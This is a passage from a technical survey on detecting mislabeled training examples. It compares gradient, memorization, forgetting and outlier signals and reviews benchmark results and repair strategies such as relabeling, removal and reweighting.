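The first two gradients point in the same direction, so they have the same cosine with b, although one dot product is ten times the other. The two measures rank the last two gradients in opposite orders. (−0.7, 2.4) is more suspect by dot product because it is longer, while (−0.3, 0.4) is more suspect by cosine because it points more directly away from b.

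The two measures always have the same sign, however, so AGRA would leave out the same examples with either one. The choice between them matters only for ranking examples or for AGRA's optional relabeling step, which compares the cosines under two possible labels.

AGRA estimates influence much as TracIn does, but on a batch of unverified examples instead of a trusted set. A negative value indicates a wrong label only if most of the batch is correctly labeled and the example's class is well represented in it.

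A batch dominated by one class can make correct labels look wrong. Suppose correctly labeled examples of a common class have the gradient (1, 0) and those of a rare class have (−0.5, 1). A batch with nine common examples and one rare one has an average gradient of (0.85, 0.1). Its dot product with the rare gradient is −0.325, so AGRA would leave out every correctly labeled rare example. With equal numbers of both classes, the average gradient is (0.25, 0.5) and the dot product is +0.375.

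Sedova and colleagues therefore include an option to sample rare classes more often. On text messages labeled by rules, this sampling raised the spam classifier's F1 from 79.0 to 87.7 when AGRA computed its gradients from the cross-entropy loss. When AGRA used a loss based on F1 instead, the sampling lowered the classifier's F1 from 61.1 to 49.1.

AGRA's decisions also don't reliably identify wrong labels. On YouTube comments with known labels, it kept many mislabeled comments and left out many correctly labeled ones, yet the classifier's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 93.9%. Sedova and colleagues argue that a wrong label can be useful early in training. For example, "The movie was by no means great", labeled positive, can still help the model associate "great" with positive sentiment.

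### Auditing a single trained model

Li and colleagues' November 2026 paper uses gradients to find labels that a model has already memorized. Memorization shrinks an example's gradient but largely preserves its pattern, meaning how the gradient is spread over the parameters. Their label-swap audit has four steps:

1. Compute each example's gradient in the last four blocks of the network, take the absolute value of every entry, and divide by the sum.
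2. Average these patterns over the examples with each recorded label.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern, and recompute the pattern as if the example had that label.
4. Flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the recorded one.

The fit is the cosine similarity to the class's average minus the highest similarity to any other class's average. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the audit had an AUROC of 0.965. It fell to 0.784 without the division in step 1 and to 0.765 when the entries kept their signs. The class averages also need enough examples. On CIFAR-100, auditing only 500 images, about five per class, lowered the AUROC from about 0.91 to 0.80.

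Li and colleagues compared the audit with confident learning on 5,000 training images per dataset, after a vision transformer had memorized nearly all the wrong labels. The table shows results for the datasets with real errors. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N have labels from online workers. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels per image, from which they drew one at random. Food-101N has photographs of dishes labeled by web search. In each pair of figures, confident learning comes first and the audit second.

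| Labels | AUROC | Actual error rate | Estimated error rate | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 0.989 / 0.958 | 8.3% | 5.8% / 4.5% | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 0.991 / 0.972 | 16.5% | 14.4% / 11.8% | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 0.967 / 0.965 | 39.4% | 34.3% / 28.9% | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.925 / 0.912 | 41.3% | 34.7% / 19.2% | 0.84 / 0.96 |
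| CIFAR-10H | 0.981 / 0.900 | 5.2% | 4.1% / 1.4% | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| Food-101N | 0.891 / 0.876 | 19.2% | 19.8% / 13.1% | 0.46 / 0.74 |

The paper reports no significant difference in AUROC over 11 settings, but five of those used random errors. In the six with real errors, confident learning always ranked the labels better, though sometimes only slightly. The audit's flags were more often right, but the audit underestimated the error rate every time.

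Confident learning accurately estimated how much of Food-101N is mislabeled only because its false alarms happened to offset the errors it missed. Fewer than half of the examples it flagged were mislabeled, and it found only about 48% of the errors. The audit found about 50% while flagging a third fewer examples.

The audit did much better than confident learning when errors were consistent. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class, the audit's AUROC was 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.919 and 0.691 for confident learning. The extra models that confident learning trains can all learn the same systematic error, as in the advertisement example.

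Confident learning also requires the training recipe and four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes on one GPU to score all 50,000 images. Auditing the same images took 146 seconds, roughly a ninth of the time. The paper reports a difference of about a hundredfold because it uses the 14 seconds the audit took on only 5,000 images.

A developer who still has an early checkpoint may need neither method, because the loss after two epochs ranked the CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N labels slightly better than either method did.

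## Telling mislabeled examples from rare, ambiguous and anomalous ones

The signals described so far all measure how badly an example's label fits the rest of the data. A wrong label is one reason for a bad fit, but the example may also be rare or ambiguous, or come from a different source. A script that deletes the top-ranked examples doesn't distinguish between these cases, though a person who looks at the examples often can.

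### Four kinds of region

How much a high score means depends on how many similar examples the dataset has and whether their labels agree. George and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| | Labels agree | Labels conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar examples | A different label is almost certainly wrong | Neither of the common labels counts as wrong |
| Few similar examples | The shared label is probably right, but there is little evidence | The example may be an error, a rare exception or close to a class boundary |

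A developer who has many similar examples can estimate how often each label occurs. If half of them have one label and half have another, neither label is wrong, and more data won't change that. More data would help when there are only a few similar examples, but the developer doesn't have it.

The table also assumes that examples with similar features are similar in ways relevant to the label. A Bedlington terrier, for example, is a dog that looks like a lamb. If a model's features mostly capture white, woolly coats, a photograph of the terrier will be close to hundreds of photographs of sheep in feature space, and its correct label, "dog", will look like an obvious error.

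### Why a lone exception and a lone error look the same

Suppose an archive contains a small, blurry photograph of a woolly animal labeled "dog". The animal could be a Bedlington terrier, or it could be a mislabeled lamb. Every signal is calculated from the photographs and labels, which are the same in both cases, so it gives the same score whether or not the label is correct.

A sharper photograph of a Bedlington terrier would help a person identify it, but might not help a model that has never seen another one. Suppose a model classifies images as "dog" or "sheep" and gives this photograph a "dog" probability of 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), where φ is a parameter that affects no other image. If φ starts at 0, the loss is 0.69 with either label. Training raises φ if the label is "dog" and lowers it at the same rate if the label is "sheep". The loss, margin, gradient length and self-influence are therefore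 the same for both labels at every step, so they can't be used to tell which label is right. If the model also uses features that the dog shares with lambs, the correct label will look more suspect than the wrong one.

Telling a photo of a rare dog breed from a mislabeled one requires information from outside the dataset, such as a knowledgeable reviewer, a trusted example of the same breed or a model trained on other data. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) tested one such check in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*. It uses CLIP to compare each image with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and flags the image if another class matches better than the recorded one. If CLIP's training data included many Bedlington terriers, it may match a photo of one to the correct class even when the breed is rare in the dataset being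 checked.

### Four test cases

We can predict from the definitions of the signals what would happen to four awkward kinds of example when a network is partway through training and has not yet memorized all of its training data.

| Example | Self-influence | Loss | AUM | Vote of ten neighbors | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only photograph of an unusual breed | High | High | Low | Against the label | Keep it |
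| A sentence with two defensible labels | Medium | Medium | Near zero | Split | Keep it or record both labels |
| A cluster of foreign images sharing one label | Low | Low | High | For the label | Remove it |
| An error that appears twice | Lower than for a single error | Falls sooner | Higher than for a single error | Against the label | Correct both copies |

Every signal wrongly flags the photograph of the Bedlington as mislabeled. No other example supports its label, so the model learns it late and would misclassify it if it were removed from the training set. Its nearest neighbors are sheep or other breeds of dog, depending on the features.

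"The film is so bad that it's hilarious" could count as a positive or a negative review. If the dataset has many such sentences and annotators split evenly, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. By comparison, the loss is 0.05 for a label given a probability of 0.95 and 3.0 for one given 0.05. The sentence therefore ranks in the middle, below clear errors, and a reviewer who reaches it will find nothing to correct.

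Suppose someone mixes 50 pictures of shoes into a set of handwritten digits and labels them all "7". The network quickly learns to classify shoes as 7s because all the shoe pictures have that label. Each shoe's nearest neighbors are other shoes labeled "7", so a vote among them doesn't flag the label either. None of Myrtakis and colleagues' influence signals detected clusters like this one.

If a photograph of a bird labeled "dog" appears twice in the training data, each copy has little exact self-influence, because removing one leaves the other in place. The model also trains on the photograph twice per epoch, so it memorizes the label sooner, which lowers the loss and raises AUM. Checking the label with models trained on other parts of the data may not help, because with four parts, the second copy is in the training data about three times out of four.

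A vote among ten neighbors works better, because the copy counts for only one vote and the other nine neighbors are mostly correctly labeled birds. But with seven copies, six of each copy's ten neighbors would have the same wrong label.

A reviewer who started at the top would therefore check the Bedlington first and might never reach the shoes.

### Memorization and its value

It would matter less that exceptions score high if models didn't need them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that they do. He defines how far a training method memorizes the label of an example z as

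mem(z) = P(a model trained with z predicts its label) − P(a model trained without z predicts its label).

If 98% of models trained with the Bedlington image classify it as a dog, but only 10% of models trained without it do, its memorization value is 0.88. This value is self-influence measured with accuracy instead of loss.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds, such as a breed seen from a particular angle, most of them rare. In a dataset of n examples, some kinds appear only once. Learning the label of such a kind raises accuracy by about 1/n if the kind makes up about 1/n of all cases, but by almost nothing if it is far rarer. One example isn't enough to tell which is true, so the most accurate approach is to memorize every lone example whose label is more likely right than wrong. Some of these labels will be wrong, and the model has to memorize those too.

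The expected cost of getting a lone example wrong is the expected frequency of its kind, given that the kind appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, this is

E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each of these that a model fails to fit adds 0.47/n to its expected error rate, where n is the number of examples. With ten classes, a model that didn't memorize these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible method, which would be wrong about 15% of the time.

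The argument doesn't apply to a wrong label with many correctly labeled examples around it. The model can learn the right label from those examples, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) likewise warns that memorization may make a model worse if many labels are wrong. Feldman's calculation also assumes that a model can't predict the label of a kind of example it hasn't seen. A pretrained model often can, so not memorizing probably does less harm in fine-tuning.

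In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the data. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The images with values near 1 were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones, so the removed group helped accuracy more than random images did, even though some of its labels were wrong.

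They also looked for memorized training images that greatly improved accuracy on a particular test image of the same class, and found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

This is good evidence that single examples can matter, but it probably overstates how much. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on the same test images they then used to measure the loss. The pairs of training and test images with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those showed different but similar-looking objects.

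These results don't rule out deleting high scorers. Paul and colleagues' pruning experiments suggested that errors are concentrated at the very top of a ranking, just above examples worth keeping. Deleting the top-scoring third of the data is therefore much riskier than deleting the top one percent, and the harm falls mostly on rare kinds of examples, because no others can replace the deleted ones.

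Useful exceptions and useless or mislabeled examples both have high self-influence, but *SoK* (2023) points out that a useful exception also greatly helps at least one test example. A developer could therefore keep any training example with high self-influence that strongly helps some trusted example. But this needs a large trusted set. Only about 9% of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images were in Feldman and Zhang's pairs, so a trusted set of 500 would contain about 44 such images.

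Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster way to estimate memorization values. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed and retrained only the last layer on each sample of the training data. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 images with a memorization value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the full network. The fixed features already placed memorized images close to others with the same label. Last-layer scores from a fully trained network may therefore miss both exceptions and errors.

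### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, try to separate mislabeled examples from unusual but correctly labeled ones by how quickly a network forgets them. They divide the data into two random halves, train the network on the first until it predicts every example's given label, then continue training on only the second. A first-half example's forgetting time is the first epoch of this second stage after which the network never predicts its given label again.

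Suppose the first half contains a bird labeled "dog". The second half has many correctly labeled birds, which soon push the prediction back to "bird". If a rare example resembles nothing in the second half, nothing there contradicts its label, so the model forgets it slowly. Maini and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model in which different kinds of example have unrelated features, assuming that the second half contains no errors.

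The method was tested with random errors in 10% of the labels, and the table gives AUROC for finding them. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Signal | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time learned | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Epochs classified correctly | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean confidence | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Forgetting count in the first stage | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
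| Second-split forgetting time | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Time learned and forgetting time combined | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Mean confidence did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and the number of epochs in which the model classified an example correctly did better on CIFAR-100, although Maini and colleagues write that forgetting time beat the alternatives on every dataset.

The stronger argument for forgetting time is that the correctly labeled examples it wrongly flags are less valuable for training. In a version of CIFAR-100 with subgroups of 32 to 500 images per class, learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, while forgetting time hardly did. On CIFAR-10 without added errors, removing the images the network learned last lowered accuracy more than removing random images, while removing those it forgot first lowered accuracy less.

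The method would probably still fail on two of the test cases. A Bedlington looks like a lamb, so it shares features with the sheep in the second half, which would make the model forget it quickly. If the duplicated bird had one copy in each half, the second copy would keep the model from forgetting the wrong label. Forgetting time also depends on the step size in the second stage. If the steps are too small, the model forgets nothing, and if they are too large, it may forget everything.

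### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples, such as flipped or cropped photographs. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (*A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, 2021) reasoned that these copies should help a model learn an unusual example more than a mislabeled one, because the wrong label still conflicts with other data. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images were atypical and another 20% had shuffled labels. They then ranked the images by the probability the model assigned to the recorded label.

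Without augmentation, the two groups overlapped more and more until the ranking couldn't separate them by the end of training. With random flips and crops, the atypical images rose in the ranking while the mislabeled ones stayed near the bottom until late in training. Augmenting every image for three epochs, and then only the 20% with the lowest probabilities, separated the groups best and kept them apart throughout training.

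In one version, the atypical images were ordinary images that appeared once, while the typical ones appeared twice. The other version used the images with the lowest C-scores, which are closer to real exceptions but include some of the dataset's original errors. Augmentation also adds no information about whether a label is right. A flipped photo of a Bedlington terrier still looks like a lamb, and extra copies of a lone mislabeled example make its wrong label easier to learn, just as they do for a rare example with a correct label.

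### Adding an outlier signal

Another option is to score the input separately from the label. If the label looks suspect but the input is ordinary, the example is probably mislabeled. If both look unusual, it needs review by someone who knows the subject. An unusual input whose label the model predicts easily may belong to a group of examples that don't belong in the dataset, which a label-error score alone would miss.

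The right outlier signal depends on the cluster. Distance to the nearest neighbors won't identify a cluster of shoe images labeled "7", because each shoe has other shoes nearby. Distance to the average of all examples labeled "7" might, as long as most of them really are 7s. The features should come from a network that wasn't trained on these labels, since that training would move the shoes closer to the digits.

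The evidence for combining the two is indirect. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) compared 13 signals on eight kinds of difficult example, in more than 14,000 setups. They distinguish between mislabeled examples, outliers, which come from a different source, and atypical examples, which are rare but belong in the dataset. A developer may want to remove outliers but collect more atypical examples. Seedat and colleagues advise using distance-based signals mainly to find unusual inputs, not wrong labels. But they also report that one such signal, the distance to the class average, was very good at finding feature-dependent label errors.

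Signals based on the model's confidence or margin during training, such as mean confidence and AUM, did best overall and were among the most repeatable. Uniform label errors and images from a different dataset were much easier to find than feature-dependent errors and atypical images. Gradient-based signals such as GraNd did well when few examples were difficult but fell behind when more were.

These results measure how well a signal separates difficult examples from easy ones, usually with only one kind of difficulty present, but not how well it separates one kind from another. A signal that is good at finding both errors and atypical examples will put both at the top of the same list. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that none of the signals can show which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

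Seedat and colleagues' success with foreign images is also consistent with Myrtakis and colleagues' failure. Seedat and colleagues replaced images but kept the old labels, so a set of foreign images could have labels from every class, and the network could learn those labels only by memorizing them. Myrtakis and colleagues gave a whole cluster the same label, which the network learned easily.

### Examples that contradict a shortcut

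Sometimes the highest-scoring examples are the most useful ones in the dataset. Suppose nearly all the photographs of seagulls show the sea, and a model learns to recognize the sea instead of the bird. A rare photograph of a seagull over a desert has a correct label that contradicts this shortcut. Deleting it would make the shortcut more reliable on the training data. Maini and colleagues saw such examples near the top of their ranking. When they trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, the first images it forgot included horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds.

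Jung, Song and colleagues (2024, *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*) use self-influence to find and keep correctly labeled examples that don't fit a dataset's shortcut. They first compared self-influence with loss, gradient size and influence on the training set, using four image datasets with known shortcuts. Self-influence had a precision mostly below 25%, much worse than they had expected from its use in finding wrong labels. A seagull over a desert is harder to detect this way because it still looks like a seagull, and the model learns enough about seagulls during training to fit it.

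They therefore compute self-influence after only five epochs, when the model relies mostly on the shortcut. They also train that model with a loss that gives more weight to examples that are already easy for it, which makes it rely on the shortcut even more. The table gives each method's precision when the number of examples it flags equals the number that contradict the shortcut. Flagging examples at random would give a precision equal to the percentage in the first column.

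| Dataset and share contradicting the shortcut | Ordinary self-influence | Modified self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 32% | 92% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 38% | 44% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 63% | 38% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 20% | 41% | 69% |

The modified version was usually better, with one clear exception. Jung and colleagues describe computing both scores after five epochs of training, so the improvement in this table may come only from the changed loss. They compare the new score with ordinary self-influence but not with the plain loss of the same early model, which would take less compute, so it is unclear how much self-influence itself contributes.

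They select the 100 highest-scoring examples in each class in three runs with different random starts, and keep the examples selected in all three. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% of images contradicting the shortcut, this raised precision from 25% to 68%. They then fine-tune the original model on these examples, mixed with some of the remaining data. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 69% to 88%.

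Mislabeled examples would also contradict the shortcut, and all three runs could easily select them. Fine-tuning on them would teach the model those errors, so someone should check the selected examples' labels before fine-tuning.

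## Comparisons across signals and the effect of removing or relabeling

Researchers who propose a signal usually compare it with only one or two others, as Pickler and colleagues point out, often on the same few image collections with random errors. These comparisons are little help to someone with a table of customer records, who needs to know which signal to use and whether acting on its ranking will improve the final model. Larger benchmarks address both questions, but their results only partly agree.

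### Four parts of a detector

George and colleagues describe most detectors as a combination of four choices. The base model is the type of model trained on the data. The probe is the number computed from that model for each example, such as a loss or a margin. The ensemble is the set of models to probe, which may come from successive epochs of one run or from training on different samples. The aggregation combines the numbers for each example into one score. Five familiar signals fit this scheme as follows.

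| Signal | Base model | Probe | Ensemble | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Neural network | Loss | None | None |
| AUM | Neural network | Margin | Epochs of one run | Sum |
| TracIn self-influence | Neural network | Squared gradient length | Checkpoints of one run | Sum |
| Forgetting count | Neural network | Whether the prediction matches the label | Epochs of one run | Number of changes |
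| Confident learning | Neural network | Probability of the recorded label | Models trained on different samples | Mean |

Changing one entry gives a new detector. For example, gradient-boosted trees have no epochs, but training adds one small tree at a time to correct errors that the earlier ones made. George and colleagues computed each example's margin after each added tree and summed that example's margins to get a version of AUM for trees.

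Variance of gradients has to be adjusted to work with a linear model. It uses the slope of a logit with respect to the input, which in a linear model is the same for every example, so the score can't rank the examples. George and colleagues instead used the slope of the predicted probability, which varies between examples. With this change, the score was among the best detectors they tested with a linear model.

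### A benchmark with errors from labeling rules

The researchers compared ten detectors on ten text datasets and nine tabular ones, including film reviews, text messages and census records. Each dataset had correct labels and a set of automatic labeling rules. A majority vote of the rules gave each example its noisy label, and the researchers dropped examples that no rule covered. The rules' error rate ranged from 3% to 50%.

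For comparison, they also replaced a random 30% of the correct labels with classes drawn at random. The draw could pick the correct class again, which happened about half the time in the 15 datasets with two classes. Only about 15% of the labels in those datasets were therefore wrong, compared with an average of about 25% for the rules.

Both the base models and the final classifiers were linear models or boosted trees. The researchers tried 12 random settings for the detector's model, 12 for the final classifier, and ten cutoffs, from removing nothing to removing the most suspect 90% of examples. They trained about 3 million models in total. They scaled the final classifier's test loss so that 200 means training on all the data, including the errors, and 100 means training on only the correctly labeled examples. A score of 150 means cleaning closed half the gap.

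In one test, George and colleagues gave the 10% most suspect examples their correct labels. On most datasets, this lowered the test loss more than correcting a random 10% did. AGRA, which compares an example's gradient with the average gradient of a random batch, was the most consistent detector, but the detectors' results overlapped too much for the researchers to name a clear winner.

Removing suspect examples also helped most of the time, provided that the researchers chose the cutoff using verified labels. For a few detectors, it was no better than keeping everything. The comparison was demanding because the researchers also tuned the classifier trained on all the data, and strong regularization already stops a model from fitting many isolated errors. After cleaning, the best classifiers usually needed less regularization.

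Filtering worked less well on errors from rules than on random errors, perhaps partly because the rules made more errors. More troubling, performance on random errors had no clear relation to performance on errors from rules. Myrtakis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared four influence signals. Self-influence did best on uniform noise but much worse when the errors affected a single class. Random label flips are therefore a poor test for choosing a detector for rule-labeled data.

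A detector's AUROC was also only weakly related to the quality of the final classifier. Two detectors can make the same number of mistakes but discard different good examples, some more useful than others. Most detectors also removed a larger share of the minority class, whose examples are harder to learn and so look more suspect. This imbalance can't fully explain the weak relationship, however, because removing the same share of every class made no consistent difference.

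Detection was better on datasets where the base model was a good classifier, and the linear model was usually a better base than boosted trees. George and colleagues found no benefit from using one kind of model for detection and the other for the final classifier, though they had expected this to combine the strengths of both.

### Tuning on noisy labels

Automating cleaning requires a rule for how many examples to remove. The usual method is to try several cutoffs and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. When the validation labels had the same kinds of errors as the training labels, this method gave no improvement over training on all the data, and most of the time the selected cutoff removed no examples.

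Suppose a labeling rule marks every newsletter as spam in both the training set and the validation set. If a detector finds the mislabeled newsletters in the training set and the developer removes them, the retrained model may correctly classify newsletters as legitimate. Its validation loss is then higher because the validation labels are still wrong, and the developer concludes that cleaning made the model worse.

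George and colleagues therefore consider the need for verified validation labels a fundamental flaw of automatic filtering. Someone with verified labels could train on them directly instead of only using them to pick a cutoff. Another option is biquality learning, which trains on a small trusted set and a large untrusted set together and can reweight or relabel each untrusted example. The benchmark includes neither alternative, so it doesn't test their claimed advantage over filtering. Verified labels can also be used for calibration, as in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*.

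The objection is much weaker when a person inspects the ranked examples. The reviewer leaves correctly labeled examples unchanged, so a false alarm takes time but doesn't remove anything useful. The reviewer also doesn't need a validation set to decide when to stop, and every inspected example becomes a verified one. But these examples aren't a random sample, so they aren't enough on their own to estimate the dataset's error rate or test the final model.

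### Images, text, tables and time series

Goswami and colleagues built AQuA from 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series. They tested AUM, confident learning, the neighbor vote SimiFeat, and CINCER, which uses a score similar to AUM's and also retrieves training examples that contradict the suspect label. They injected four kinds of error into 0%, 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels, removed the flagged examples, and trained two or three types of classifier on the rest. They ran 2,400 experiments in all.

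The table gives averages over the 16 datasets with reported results, under uniform noise. Both columns are F1 scores weighted by class size, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Finding errors | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 76 | 69.7 |
| AUM | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| SimiFeat | 78.4 | 69.6 |
| CINCER | 79.0 | 71.1 |
| Confident learning | 53.7 | 53.9 |

Even the best detectors scored only about three points higher than flagging nothing, partly because of a flaw in the measure. Over all four kinds of noise, SimiFeat ranked first at finding errors, closely followed by CINCER. Goswami and colleagues found no significant difference in the final classifier between using SimiFeat, CINCER, AUM or no cleaning, and concluded that the classifiers were already fairly robust to label errors.

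Confident learning probably did so badly because it flagged far too many examples. With no injected errors, removing the examples it flagged lowered the final score from 74 to 46 on CIFAR-10 and from 92 to 57 on a table of bean measurements. The researchers did little tuning of any method, partly because a developer who doesn't know where the errors are can't tune much either.

### Photographs with a pretrained network

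In the study of real-world vision datasets, Srikanth and colleagues gave every method the same pretrained CLIP image network. They first tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three kinds of injected error and with the labels of a single online worker. They tested SimiFeat, TracIn, confident learning, matching images to class names with CLIP, and their own detector, SEMD. SEMD trains a logistic regression on CLIP's features, averages its predictions over altered copies of each image, and applies confident learning to the result.

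SEMD needed 2 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with 10 for TracIn and 40 for confident learning with full training. It had the highest F1, 0.85 against 0.75 for the next best method, when each CIFAR-100 class had 30% of its labels changed to one other class. But on the human labels, it came last on CIFAR-100 and next to last on CIFAR-10.

The comparison is uneven in two ways. First, SEMD and SimiFeat averaged over altered images, while TracIn and confident learning did not. When TracIn also used altered images in a supplementary test, it beat SEMD's main score in three of the four settings on each dataset. Second, TracIn's cutoff came from confident learning. TracIn's F1 fell sharply at much higher or lower cutoffs, and its 10-hour runtime excludes the 40 hours it took to find the cutoff it used.

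F1 also has to be compared with the score from flagging every example, which rises with the error rate. When 60% of labels are wrong, that score is 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75. Confident learning's F1 was barely higher on CIFAR-10, at 0.77, and lower on CIFAR-100, at 0.73.

### Satellite and aerial images

In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) compared AUM, confident learning and TopoFilter on UC Merced and EuroSAT, two collections of overhead images sorted by land use. TopoFilter links images that are close together in the network's feature space, keeps the largest connected group in each class, and drops images with too many differently labeled neighbors. It repeats this selection every five epochs during training.

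The experiments used training sets with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the labels changed, either uniformly or with each class's errors spread over many or few other classes. There were 24 combinations of dataset, error rate and error type, each run three times. The validation and test labels stayed clean.

TopoFilter had the highest precision in 12 of the 24 settings and the highest recall in 13. Confident learning had the lowest recall in 23 settings, but it was usually the best at estimating how many labels were wrong. TopoFilter also led to the most accurate final classifier in 11 settings but the least accurate in 9, so it is a risky choice for someone who doesn't know the error rate.

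Cleaning helped much more here than in AQuA. With 10% wrong labels, it recovered an average of 2.6 of the 3.7 points of accuracy lost to the errors. The average gain was 11.2 points at an error rate of 30% and 15.5 points at 50%, but only 4.1 at 70%. At that rate, AUM and TopoFilter overestimated the number of errors and sometimes left less than a tenth of the training images. The remaining labels were cleaner, but the classifier had too few images to learn from. When 70% of labels were wrong and the errors went to only a few classes, cleaning often didn't lower the label error rate, and accuracy usually fell.

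### Why the results disagree

The following table shows results from these benchmarks and from two other studies. The numbers in parentheses are reference points for the same test.

| Signal | Data | Noise | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGRA | 19 text and tabular datasets | Labeling rules | Test loss after correcting 10% of labels | Most consistent improvement | George and colleagues |
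| SimiFeat | CIFAR-10 | Class-dependent | Weighted F1 | 93.6 (confident learning: 42.6) | Goswami and colleagues |
| TracIn self-influence | CIFAR-10 | One worker, 17% | F1 | 0.91 (flagging everything: 0.29) | Srikanth and colleagues |
| CLIP and class names | CIFAR-100 | One worker, 40% | F1 | 0.78 (flagging everything: 0.57) | Srikanth and colleagues |
| TopoFilter | Satellite and aerial images | Uniform and class-dependent, 10–70% | Accuracy after removal | Best of three in 11 of 24 settings | Kröber and colleagues |
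| Confident learning | RVL-CDIP test pages | Original labels, 12% | Precision when checking as many pages as there are errors | 35–40% (random order: 12%) | Larson and Leach |
| TracIn self-influence | News articles | Human, 38% | AUROC | 0.84–0.85 (chance: 0.50) | Li and colleagues |
| Loss of the final model | News articles | Human, 38% | AUROC | 0.46–0.65 (chance: 0.50) | Li and colleagues |

The measures, error rates and data differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. They do show how much a method's results depend on its cutoff for flagging examples. Confident learning came last in AQuA and had the lowest recall on the satellite and aerial images, yet it had a high AUROC, which ignores the cutoff, in Li and colleagues' image tests. It seems to have flagged too many examples in AQuA. On RVL-CDIP it flagged too few, because it estimated that 2% to 6% of the test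 labels were wrong, while the hand check had found errors or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. This helps explain why it missed most of the errors there. A reviewer who ignored its cutoff and checked the 4,719 most suspect pages, the same number as the hand check had found wrong or doubtful, would have found 35% to 40% of the wrong or doubtful pages.

The benefit of cleaning depends just as much on what it is compared with. Li and colleagues removed the labels flagged by their label-swap audit and retrained, which raised test accuracy in all 22 of their image settings, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. But the original models had trained for 40 epochs or more, well past their peak accuracy, so that they memorized the errors. Stopping earlier would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy without any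 cleaning. George and colleagues tuned their baseline more carefully and saw less consistent gains.

### What to do with a ranking

A developer can act on a suspect label in five main ways:

- inspect the example and correct the label if it is wrong;
- replace the label automatically, usually with a model's prediction;
- remove the example;
- keep it but give it less weight in training;
- keep the input and discard the label.

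Reweighting changes the training objective from the average loss to

Σᵢ wᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

where wᵢ is close to 1 for a trusted example and smaller for a suspect one. A weight of 0 is the same as removal. Discarding only the label turns the task into semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled and unlabeled inputs together. This keeps the original mix of inputs, including rare ones, but it makes sense only if the input itself is good.

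The options have very different effects on the error rate. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 80 of those are among the 200 most suspect. The table assumes that a reviewer makes no mistakes, that reweighting gives the flagged examples a weight of ¼, and that automatic relabeling changes every flagged label and picks the correct class for 73% of the wrong ones.

| Repair | Labeled examples left | Share of wrong labels |
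|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% |
| Inspect and correct | 1,000 | 2% |
| Remove | 800 | 2.5% |
| Discard the label only | 800, plus 200 unlabeled inputs | 2.5% |
| Reweight | 1,000 | 4.7% by weight |
| Relabel automatically | 1,000 | 16% |

Automatic relabeling makes this dataset worse because it turns 120 correct labels into wrong ones. If P is the precision of the flags and r is the share of flagged errors that get the correct new label, relabeling lowers the number of errors only if P × r is greater than 1 − P, that is, if

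P > 1/(1 + r).

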